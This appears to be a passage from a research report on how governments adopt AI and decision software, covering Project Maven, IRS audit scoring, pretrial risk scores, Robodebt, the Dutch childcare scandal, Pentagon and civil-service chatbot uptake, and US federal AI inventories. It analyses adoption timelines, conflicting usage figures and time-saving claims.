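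Even 100,000 users are about 3% of the three million people Stanley hopes to reach, and far fewer than use the Pentagon's general chatbot platform. Many of them may have nothing to do with strikes, because by September Pentagon staff were also using Maven for logistics, troop readiness and budget data (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to authorised staff at every level from 1 October, but that an updated plan for putting Maven into practice would follow separately, which leaves many marines at only level one of adoption.

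### Did Maven meet its deadline?

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own continuing line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including moving control of the system to the Pentagon's AI office and its contracts to an existing Army agreement. He also allowed the Pentagon's research office to change the timetable if a task would disrupt service to troops, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

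The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it met the deadline. In May Stanley described the change as still under way. In late November the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the program, and an anonymous source said that the director appointed in August had already left (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The money may also be late, since the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in fiscal 2027, but in early December the government was still running on the stopgap funding law.

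Every combatant command was already using Maven when Feinberg wrote his memo, so a missed deadline would be weak evidence about how much the military relies on it. Palantir has also said that an earlier version became a program of record at another agency in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Someone who dated adoption by program-of-record status could therefore choose either 2023, when Maven had at most a few thousand users, or late 2026 at the earliest.

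Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven would not have grown so quickly if it had become an official program of record sooner, because it succeeded with very little structure. She also thought the armed services had put off organising training and maintenance because Maven lacked that status.

### What does Maven decide?

Maven's software proposes targets and ranks the ways to strike them, while people confirm the targets and give the orders. That puts it at level three if officers examine the proposals before approving them, and at level four if they mostly just accept them.

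Stanley said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That averages 342 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on one target, because many people work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the target list before the war. The Pentagon does not seem to have published review times or how often officers reject what the software proposes.

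Claims about speed are hard to use for the same reason. In one statement to Congress, Stanley said that Maven had cut targeting "from days into seconds" and the time to coordinate it in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He didn't define either figure, and they probably cover different parts of the process.

Analysts had good reason to check Maven's labels. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in one army corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has improved since then. According to a former Maven official cited by CSIS, language models in Maven can now also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop plans. Checking a plan takes an officer much longer than checking a label against the picture.

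A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, though the Pentagon's video demonstration could easily give that impression. The official expected a bigger change if the military began directing strikes from Maven instead of using it to find targets for people to review.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and declared it technically ready on 22 June 2026, about 15 months later. It has full security approval for exercises and missions, but NATO still has to introduce it across its subordinate headquarters (NATO (2026)). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Buyers like these can skip much of the development that took the Americans years, so they may need less time to make the software routine.

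### Choosing tax returns to audit

Since 1969, the IRS has used statistics to choose which tax returns to audit. An audit obliges the taxpayer to produce records and often leads to a bill, though it doesn't by itself change what they owe.

To build its formula, the IRS first had examiners audit a random sample of returns line by line. Statisticians then compared returns that needed large corrections with those that needed little or none. The method, discriminant analysis, gives each return a score:

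S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature of the return, such as the ratio of deductions to income, and each w is a weight. The statisticians choose the weights that best separate the two groups. For example, if someone with an income of $60,000 claims $25,000 in charitable gifts, that ratio could raise the score a lot. The IRS keeps the weights secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

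An experienced employee then reviews the high-scoring returns and decides which to audit and which entries to question. This is level three, though the software strongly influences the outcome because a low-scoring return may never reach that employee. By the mid-1970s the IRS was using the formula to select most of the individual returns it audited, so the formula became routine within about five years. Collecting and analysing the random audits beforehand had taken roughly another five years.

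The formula fitted easily into the IRS's work because the agency already had the returns on computers, taxpayers did not have to do anything differently, and examiners still made the final decision. Examiners could also see fairly soon whether the audits turned up errors.

The IRS found it harder to keep the formula up to date. Updating it required random audits, which are expensive, and unpleasant for people who have done nothing wrong. The agency dropped plans for a new round in 1995 after Congress objected, and kept scoring returns with formulas based on 1988 data into the 2000s.

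Some audits have since reached level five. For certain claims to the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, IRS software opens the audit, mails a letter asking for documents and can close the case if the taxpayer never replies. An examiner may see the file only if the taxpayer replies. The IRS has worked this way since the early 2000s.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though the agency doesn't record race. Much of the gap came from how its software selected earned income credit claims for audit. The IRS acknowledged a disparity and promised to change its methods. The problem had gone unmeasured for years, partly because outsiders could not see how the agency chose its audits.

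### Risk scores for pretrial release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. A risk score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the most common scores, adds up points for nine factors, including age, past convictions and earlier failures to appear. Before there was software for this, a project in Manhattan began scoring defendants on paper in 1961 to show judges which of them could safely go home without paying bail.

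Kentucky has some of the best evidence on how judges respond to risk scores. Its staff had scored defendants for years, but a law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score. The law also made release without payment the default for people at low or moderate risk, unless the judge gave a reason not to. Judges across the state therefore reached level three at the same time, at least formally.

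Kentucky judges did not keep following the recommendation. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail after the state's risk assessment law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Even that increase faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

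In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a review reported in 2016 found that judges departed from the recommendation in about 85% of cases. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives stronger evidence on cause and effect. Imai and colleagues randomly chose whether the judge would receive the score in each of about 1,900 cases, and reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that receiving it made little difference to the judge's decisions on average.

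Judges may depart from a score because they know something it leaves out, such as a threat the defendant made in court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tested whether such departures improved bail decisions in a large American city. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Judges who often depart from the scores are therefore still making the decisions, but not necessarily better ones.

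Some former supporters have turned against the scores, mainly because past arrests may reflect where the police patrol as well as how people behave. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted them, withdrew its support in 2020. That November, Californians voted down a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Many other places still use the scores.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme decided whether people on benefits had been overpaid. By law, most working-age benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The welfare agency compared people's fortnightly reports with the tax office's figure for their yearly income. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the agency divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

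Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging spreads this into A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

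The agency began using Robodebt in July 2015, with staff still handling the cases, and moved it online the following year. Before Robodebt, the agency checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and officers often asked employers for missing details. Under the scheme, it sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find old payslips themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. Many people who did not reply, or never received the letter, got a debt that no officer had properly examined. For them, the scheme had reached level five within about a year.

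Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and conceded in court that month that a debt based on it was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands. In 2023 it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

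### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim back much of their childcare costs, but they have to pay part themselves. For years the tax authority, which pays the benefit, took an all-or-nothing approach to this rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a last payment of €300 to the nursery might have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials also treated many small mistakes as fraud and refused those parents a payment plan.

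In 2013 the authority began using a program that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, and parents could lose their payments during the review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of why the program had picked an application. The program also treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The program was at level three from the start, because an official still made each decision, but it determined which families faced the harsh rule.

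The authority used the program for about six years. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court rejected the all-or-nothing approach it had long accepted. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had been an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Some had lost their homes or jobs over debts of tens of thousands of euros. More than 1,000 children of affected parents went into care, although statisticians could not show that the scandal was the cause.

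### Was the software to blame, or the policy?

Both schemes would have been unjust even without software. An officer could have done Robodebt's central calculation, a division by 26, by hand, and it would have been just as unlawful. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves, with the courts' approval. They had also pursued many parents because of suspicions about a particular childcare agency, without using the risk program. A perfectly accurate program would have sent fewer innocent families for review, but families who had made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous debts.

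Software mattered more in Australia because it removed a limit on how many people the government could harm. At the old rate of 20,000 checks a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Some would have phoned an employer and found that there was no debt. In the Netherlands, the software's most distinctive effect was to direct suspicion towards people with foreign nationality while hiding the reason from the officials who reviewed their claims.

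The history of risk scores also suggests that policy matters more than software. New Jersey began using the Public Safety Assessment statewide in January 2017, and its pretrial jail population fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Kentucky had used the same tool since 2013 with much less effect. A new law in New Jersey had also almost abolished cash bail, and part of the fall came before the scores were in use. The law and the preparations for it therefore probably explain most of the difference.

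Robodebt shows that a government can reach level five in about a year if it already holds the data, the rule is simple and nobody stops the project to settle the legal question. The government used a calculation its staff already understood and records it already received, so it avoided most of the work that delays larger systems. The legal check would have taken longer, and the scheme eventually collapsed because the government skipped it.

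### Years from first use to routine reliance

These five cases cannot give a typical lag. All of them are famous, and researchers have paid much less attention to decision software that agencies tried for a year and quietly dropped. Unusual support from senior officials, and later a war, also helped Maven. The lags are measured from first use rather than commercial release, because governments built much of this software themselves or paid for its development. They therefore leave out years of preparation. Kentucky's lag is best treated as a minimum, since its judges had not come to rely on the scores by the end of Stevenson's data.

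| Case | First use | Routine use | Years between | Level | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, US military | December 2017 | Between 2024 and 2026 | 6 to 8 | Three, possibly four | Still spreading |
| Audit selection, IRS | 1969 | Mid-1970s at the latest | 5 or less | Three | Still in use |
| Pretrial risk scores, Kentucky | 2011, when judges had to consider them | Judges saw them at once but did not come to rely on them | No end date | Three | Still in use |
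| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | Late 2016 | About 1 | Five for many who did not reply | Government stopped it in November 2019 |
| Childcare benefit risk program, Netherlands | 2013 | 2013 | Less than 1 | Three | Tax authority dropped it after about six years |

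## How quickly have officials taken up language models?

Officials are taking up chatbots much faster than taxpayers took up electronic filing. Roughly half of the Pentagon's staff tried its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, within about six months of its launch, but only about one in six uses it nearly every day. Most published claims about the time chatbots save are users' own estimates.

### GenAI.mil

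On 9 December 2025, staff across the US military logged in and saw a pop-up message that read "I want YOU to use AI". People in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. The message advertised GenAI.mil, which at first offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff can ask it questions, upload documents for it to draw on, and build "agents", which here are mostly chatbots set up for one task.

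Most of the uses staff described to DefenseScoop were office work, such as writing emails, award nominations, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used the chatbot to draft procedures for his whole company and said it covered points he had not considered. A reservist used it to write 60-day training plans, and the plans were fine but left out military terms. These uses are all at level two of adoption.

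| Date in 2026 | Reported users of GenAI.mil |
|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million |
| 22 May | 1.3 million |
| 12 June | 1.5 million |
| 30 June | 1.7 million |
| 22 September | 1.7 million |

All of these figures come from Pentagon officials, and most count anyone who has ever used the platform. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* gives the February count, and DefenseScoop (2026) gives the April one. Edwards reported the count for 30 June.

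GenAI.mil gained 1.1 million users in its first eight weeks, then only about 200,000 in the next sixteen. Another 400,000 joined in the six weeks to the end of June. ChatGPT was not added until 31 August, so it can't explain that second jump. Electronic tax filing took 19 years from its first pilot to reach half of individual returns. But the tax figure counts only returns filed electronically that year, while the GenAI.mil figure still includes a soldier who asked Gemini one question in December.

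### Conflicting counts

Officials have given figures for GenAI.mil that can't all be right. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in June that there were just 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, took this to be the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch. But Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

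Mazol's date is more plausible. The Air Force launched an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, and more than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried it in the first three months, according to Military Times (2024). By December 2025, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The number of people who had tried an official chatbot therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4 between December and September, not 21.

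Michael also said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The Pentagon's own count of prompts makes this very unlikely. Users had entered about 57 million prompts by 22 May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 350,000 a day since the launch, or 500,000 if people used it only on working days. Each daily user enters at least one prompt a day, so even the higher rate would have had to triple in three weeks for Michael to be right. Mazol's September estimate of about 500,000 "power users" who seem to use AI nearly every day fits the prompt count much better, provided that use kept growing over the summer.

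Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil since it launched. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the figure from June, before ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok brought in more people. Or the higher count may include people twice if they used two of the chatbots. The Pentagon does not seem to have explained the difference, so 1.7 million is the safer figure.

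### Why it spread so fast

The Pentagon had either finished the slow stages of adoption before the launch or did not need them. It had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. The War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said in its launch announcement that Gemini had approval for sensitive unclassified data on the first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in June that security approval there can take up to two years. The chatbot also ran on the existing unclassified network, and staff could use it without waiting for engineers to connect it to payroll or personnel records.

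Google sold the Pentagon a product that many staff already knew how to use. Michael thought this mattered a lot, because people had been using chatbots at home and "it just wasn't available at work". But one defence official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered everyone to log in to GenAI.mil, learn it and build it into their work "immediately". Within two months, every military service except the Coast Guard, which belongs to another department, had adopted it as its main AI platform, and the Navy had made it mandatory. Orders like these probably increase logins more than regular use. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he would not use GenAI.mil until someone told him which tasks it was for. Training also lagged far behind access. By mid-May the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000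 people, Stanley told Congress, or about one user in 40.

The Air Force replaced an older system, NIPRGPT, in three weeks. It told users to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system by 31 December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that their chat histories would disappear, their uploaded files would not move automatically, and there was no export tool. This annoyed people, but the Air Force could do it because staff were supposed to keep official documents elsewhere. No agency could replace a pension system that way, because it holds the only complete record of what people are owed.

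The fast spread also followed a slow start. The Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and the Air Force opened NIPRGPT ten months later. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over security concerns. The Pentagon offered a commercial chatbot to its whole workforce just over three years after ChatGPT's release, and half of them had tried it about six months later.

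Growth in regular use may now depend on computing power. Stanley said in September that suppliers were putting AI into everything and that the Pentagon lacked the capacity for it. He wanted staff to use smaller models when they were good enough.

### Civilian and foreign deployments

Australia and Britain ran trials before GenAI.mil launched, but on a much smaller scale. Both tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, which Microsoft released to large organisations in November 2023. Australia's trial began two months later and Britain's main trial eleven months later. Each covered about 4% of the national government's civilian staff. Microsoft already supplied most of both governments' office software, which made it easier to start quickly.

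Australia's Digital Transformation Agency trialled Copilot from January to June 2024 with about 7,600 staff at more than 60 agencies. Only about a third used it every day, although they had volunteered or their agencies had picked them. The evaluators relied mainly on surveys and interviews. Participants thought they saved up to an hour when they summarised information, searched for it or wrote a first draft. About 61% of managers said they could not tell when their staff had used Copilot, so asking managers is a poor way to measure how widely staff use it.

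Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants at 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, or about 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licences over the same months and drew more cautious conclusions. Its users took about 1.1 actions a day with Copilot, such as asking for a summary of a meeting.

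Japan's Digital Agency built a chatbot platform called Gennai for its own staff. Between May and July 2025, about 950 of the agency's 1,200 employees used it more than 65,000 times in total, or about 68 times each, which is roughly once per working day. The agency exists to promote technology, so its staff were probably unusually keen, and use may be lower in other ministries as the government extends Gennai to them.

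Use per person at the Pentagon appears to be lower still. Its 57 million prompts came from 1.3 million people, or about 44 each in five and a half months. Most of these users had joined by early February, so the average is roughly one prompt every two working days. The three counts are not fully comparable, because a Copilot action can summarise an hour-long meeting while a prompt may be one line in a longer exchange. But in all three cases, the typical user seems to use a chatbot occasionally, and a minority seems to account for much of the activity.

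The State Department has one of the better-known civilian chatbots in the US government, StateChat. Gray Barrett, who leads AI training at the department, estimated at a conference in October 2026 that it saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). New diplomats now learn in their initial training which AI tools they may use and for what. An official at the National Institutes of Health told the same conference that staff there had mainly used AI for personal productivity a year earlier and had since moved towards applications built for a particular purpose.

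Some staff already use general chatbots for more serious work. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* examines how the US health service for veterans uses them in patient care and medical records.

### How much time do they save?

| Deployment | Basis of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StateChat, United States | One official's estimate | About 2 hours a week |
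| Copilot, Australia | Users' estimates | Up to an hour on some tasks |
| Copilot, 12 British organisations | Users' estimates | 26 minutes a day |
| Copilot, British benefits department | Survey comparing users with colleagues who had no licence | 19 minutes a day |
| Copilot, British business department | Observed tasks, with and without Copilot | Emails slightly faster, slides about 7 minutes faster but worse, data analysis slower and worse |

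Only the last row is based on evaluators watching people work. With Copilot, staff at the business department wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but less accurately, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and with more mistakes. The sessions were small and the software has improved greatly since 2024, so the results are a poor guide to today's models. They are better evidence that a task can feel easier without taking much less time. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

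The benefits department, which pays pensions and Universal Credit, ran its trial with about 3,500 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. Its evaluators adjusted for differences between staff with and without licences, which makes its estimate of 19 minutes saved more credible than the estimate of 26. But they still relied on staff to report their own time savings, and staff who are good with software may have been more likely to get a licence.

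The usage figures give another reason to doubt the larger estimates. If people in the main British trial used Copilot as often as those at the business department, each use would have had to save about 23 minutes for the total to reach 26 minutes a day. Using it to summarise a long report might save that much, but using it for emails and slides saved far less when those tasks were timed.

Pentagon officials have made much bigger claims with less evidence. Michael said that a report to Congress could take five hours of staff time instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, described asking a short-staffed team to produce such a report with GenAI.mil but did not say which report, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If each took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, about the work of 150 full-time employees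 in a workforce of three million.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would be weak evidence of how fast a government decides cases. An official who saves 20 minutes on emails may use them to review another claim, check the current one more carefully or finish work on time. The trials did not follow cases from application to decision, so they can't show which of these happened.

### Use without approval

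Many officials were using public chatbots before their employers provided one. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, surveyed 938 people working in health, education, social care and emergency services and published the results in January 2024. About 22% said they used generative AI at work, although few public bodies had bought it for their staff by then.

The 2025 survey by Esnaashari and colleagues suggests that the gap later grew in the EU, though the two samples are too different to compare directly. At least 46% of its EU respondents must have used generative AI at work without reporting that their organisation had adopted AI. Not all of them were breaking rules, since some employers allow staff to use public chatbots with harmless information and many have no rule at all. Neither figure shows how many people used a chatbot their employer had forbidden, or how often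 they pasted in confidential material.

That risk was one reason the Air Force built NIPRGPT, an approved tool meant to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised ones. Some of the soldiers who tried GenAI.mil in its first week told DefenseScoop that they had previously used only public chatbots for their paperwork. Because these soldiers were already using chatbots and had moved to an approved system, official user counts overstate how much new use the platform created.

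## How much of this use has reached core decisions?

Public records suggest that only a small part of this use has reached core decisions. In the latest US federal inventory, about one in eight uses of AI is high-impact, and many of those do not affect a core decision. But the inventory leaves out the armed forces and some important civilian uses, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the official who signs a decision actually made it.

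### The federal inventories

US agencies list their uses of AI every year, and OMB combines the lists into one public file. An entry can be anything from a tool that summarises meetings to a model that helps decide who gets a benefit. Each entry counts once, whether it affects ten cases a year or ten million, so the lists can't show what share of decisions is at each level of adoption.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
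|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses flagged for serious effects | Not comparable | 351 | 445 |
| Flagged share | Not comparable | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| When agencies must flag a use | Not comparable | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the outcome |

The total rose 69% in 2025, based on the 2024 count in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) report a 105% increase from a 2024 count of 1,757, which seems to be an earlier figure that OMB later updated.

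Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total would have risen by 51%. GAO also recommended that 15 agencies add missing information to their early inventories, so some of the fivefold rise since 2023 reflects better record-keeping.

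OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It does not seem to have published one for 2026 by early December, so the latest figures are about a year old.

### Are serious uses growing more slowly?

Flagged uses grew by 27% between 2024 and 2025, much more slowly than the total. Because the definition changed, this slower growth is only weak evidence that agencies are mostly adding AI to office work and keeping it away from serious decisions.

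Suppose a program suggests which disability claims to refuse, and officials read each file before deciding. The agency should have flagged this program in 2024, because the suggestion may well influence the officials. In 2025 the agency could leave it unflagged, because the officials' own reading of the file justified the decision. The 2024 count therefore included many uses at level three of adoption, while the 2025 count is closer to levels four and five.

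Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Of the 207 flagged in 2024, 175 were still flagged in 2025. Another eight were newly flagged, bringing the total to 183, a fall of 12%. If the new definition lowered the whole 2025 count by the same proportion, the old definition would have produced about 500 flagged uses, 43% more than in 2024.

A second estimate uses a new category in the 2025 inventory, which covers uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Agencies placed 110 uses in it. Adding all 110 gives 555 flagged uses, an increase of 58%. Some of the 110 might not have met the old definition either, and the old definition might have covered other uses that OMB doesn't presume to be high-impact.

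Serious uses grew by 43% to 58%, close to the 51% growth in the total without NASA. The inventories therefore give little reason to think that serious uses are growing more slowly than other uses.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would capture far more uses, including many in which the software has little effect on the decision, but agencies would have less room to argue that it doesn't apply to them.

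### From high-impact uses to core decisions

High-impact uses and core decisions overlap only partly. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and its list includes summaries of clinical data and a voice assistant for call centres. Mistakes in these could harm patients, but most such tools don't make decisions about anyone's money, rights or liberty.

Some entries clearly concern core decisions. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assign new inmates' security levels and estimate how likely they are to misbehave, according to Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half its total, support benefits processing or other services to the public.

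Such uses are a small part of the total. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online copy of OMB's data, lists 56 uses in benefits processing and 285 in law enforcement, compared with 758 in science and 424 in administration. About 750 entries are missing from its breakdown by topic, so the true numbers may be higher. Many of the 56 benefits uses may do routine work, such as sorting incoming documents.

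Most listed uses were also not yet in regular operation:

| Stage in the 2025 inventory | Uses |
|---|---|
| Not yet deployed | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |

Pilots and uses not yet deployed make up 59% of the uses with a known stage. If high-impact uses follow the same pattern, about 140 of the 445 were deployed. The real number could be quite a bit lower if agencies are more cautious with risky uses, or higher if they looked hardest for risks in systems they were already running.

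Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing before launch or a way to appeal. An agency may have tested a system and failed to report it, so this doesn't show that 85% were unsafe. But outsiders can't tell which agencies put the safeguards in place. Friedler said Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, which left her less confident that its staff were taking the same care.

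Several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for meeting OMB's rules on high-impact uses. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. A use can therefore drop out of the high-impact count while officials keep using the software as before.

### What the inventories leave out

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The inventories therefore omit GenAI.mil and Maven, even though Maven helps choose targets, which is one of the most serious decisions a state makes.

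The inventories also omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025. Rogelberg describes court documents showing that DOGE used ChatGPT to flag federal funding for diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE then cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. Cancelling a grant is a core decision, yet no inventory lists this use of a commercial chatbot. The chatbot was at level three or four, depending on how carefully anyone read the grant file after it flagged the grant.

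Agency reports only partly show the use of common commercial tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many of these tools on a separate form, but still required them to list any high-impact use individually. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If a few of those employees start asking the chatbot whether to approve a claim, their agency may not know that it has a high-impact use to report.

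Some agencies' records are incomplete. GAO recommended that the IRS clarify its internal instructions so that its inventory includes every use, and the IRS agreed. The Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The inventories also mix language models with older kinds of AI. A model that reads X-rays and a program that drafts letters each count as one use, so the totals can't show how quickly language models are reaching core decisions.

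### Registers in other countries

Registers elsewhere have similar gaps. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. The Netherlands Court of Audit later asked 70 public bodies about their AI and counted 433 systems (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). Only 5% of them were in the register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. The register also accepts simple rule-based programs, which OMB excludes, so a longer list there doesn't necessarily mean more AI.

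In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, and 37% said they had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. From 2024, the government required its departments to publish records of algorithms that affect the public. By January 2025 there were only 33 such records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Some departments may have had little to record, but slow reporting probably also kept the number low.

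One of the clearest examples of software in a core decision is the Canadian immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications, which began as a pilot in 2018. The system can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules without an officer reviewing eligibility, so this step is at level five for some applicants. An officer still checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

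None of these registers gives the share of a country's decisions that software influences, so they can't show whether the United States is ahead or behind.

### Reports to Congress

Many official documents shape core decisions. Members of Congress, for example, use the Pentagon's reports when they set its budget and rules. If a chatbot drafts a report and leaves out a programme's main problem, the omission may change how much money that programme gets, even if Congress never used any AI.

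Pentagon officials who praise AI for speeding up this work have published little about quality. One of them, Jacob Glassman, said his team told him that its AI-assisted report was "the best report we've written in the past five years", but the team was judging its own work. No one seems to have published a comparison of such reports with earlier ones, though an independent reader could make one and check the reports' facts. Emil Michael put the time needed to produce such a report with AI at five hours, which may be enough to check a short update against its sources, but probably not a long report on a weapons programme.

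### Regulations

A regulation is a core decision because it creates legal duties. In December 2025, officials at the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 colleagues how Google's Gemini could draft one. ProPublica reported the plan to use Gemini this way in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members.

The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed it into Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee said it lacked the text of the regulation. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, later said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He also said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a proposal should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

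Meeting that target would shorten only the drafting stage, since White House review, public comments and the final rule usually still follow. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time.

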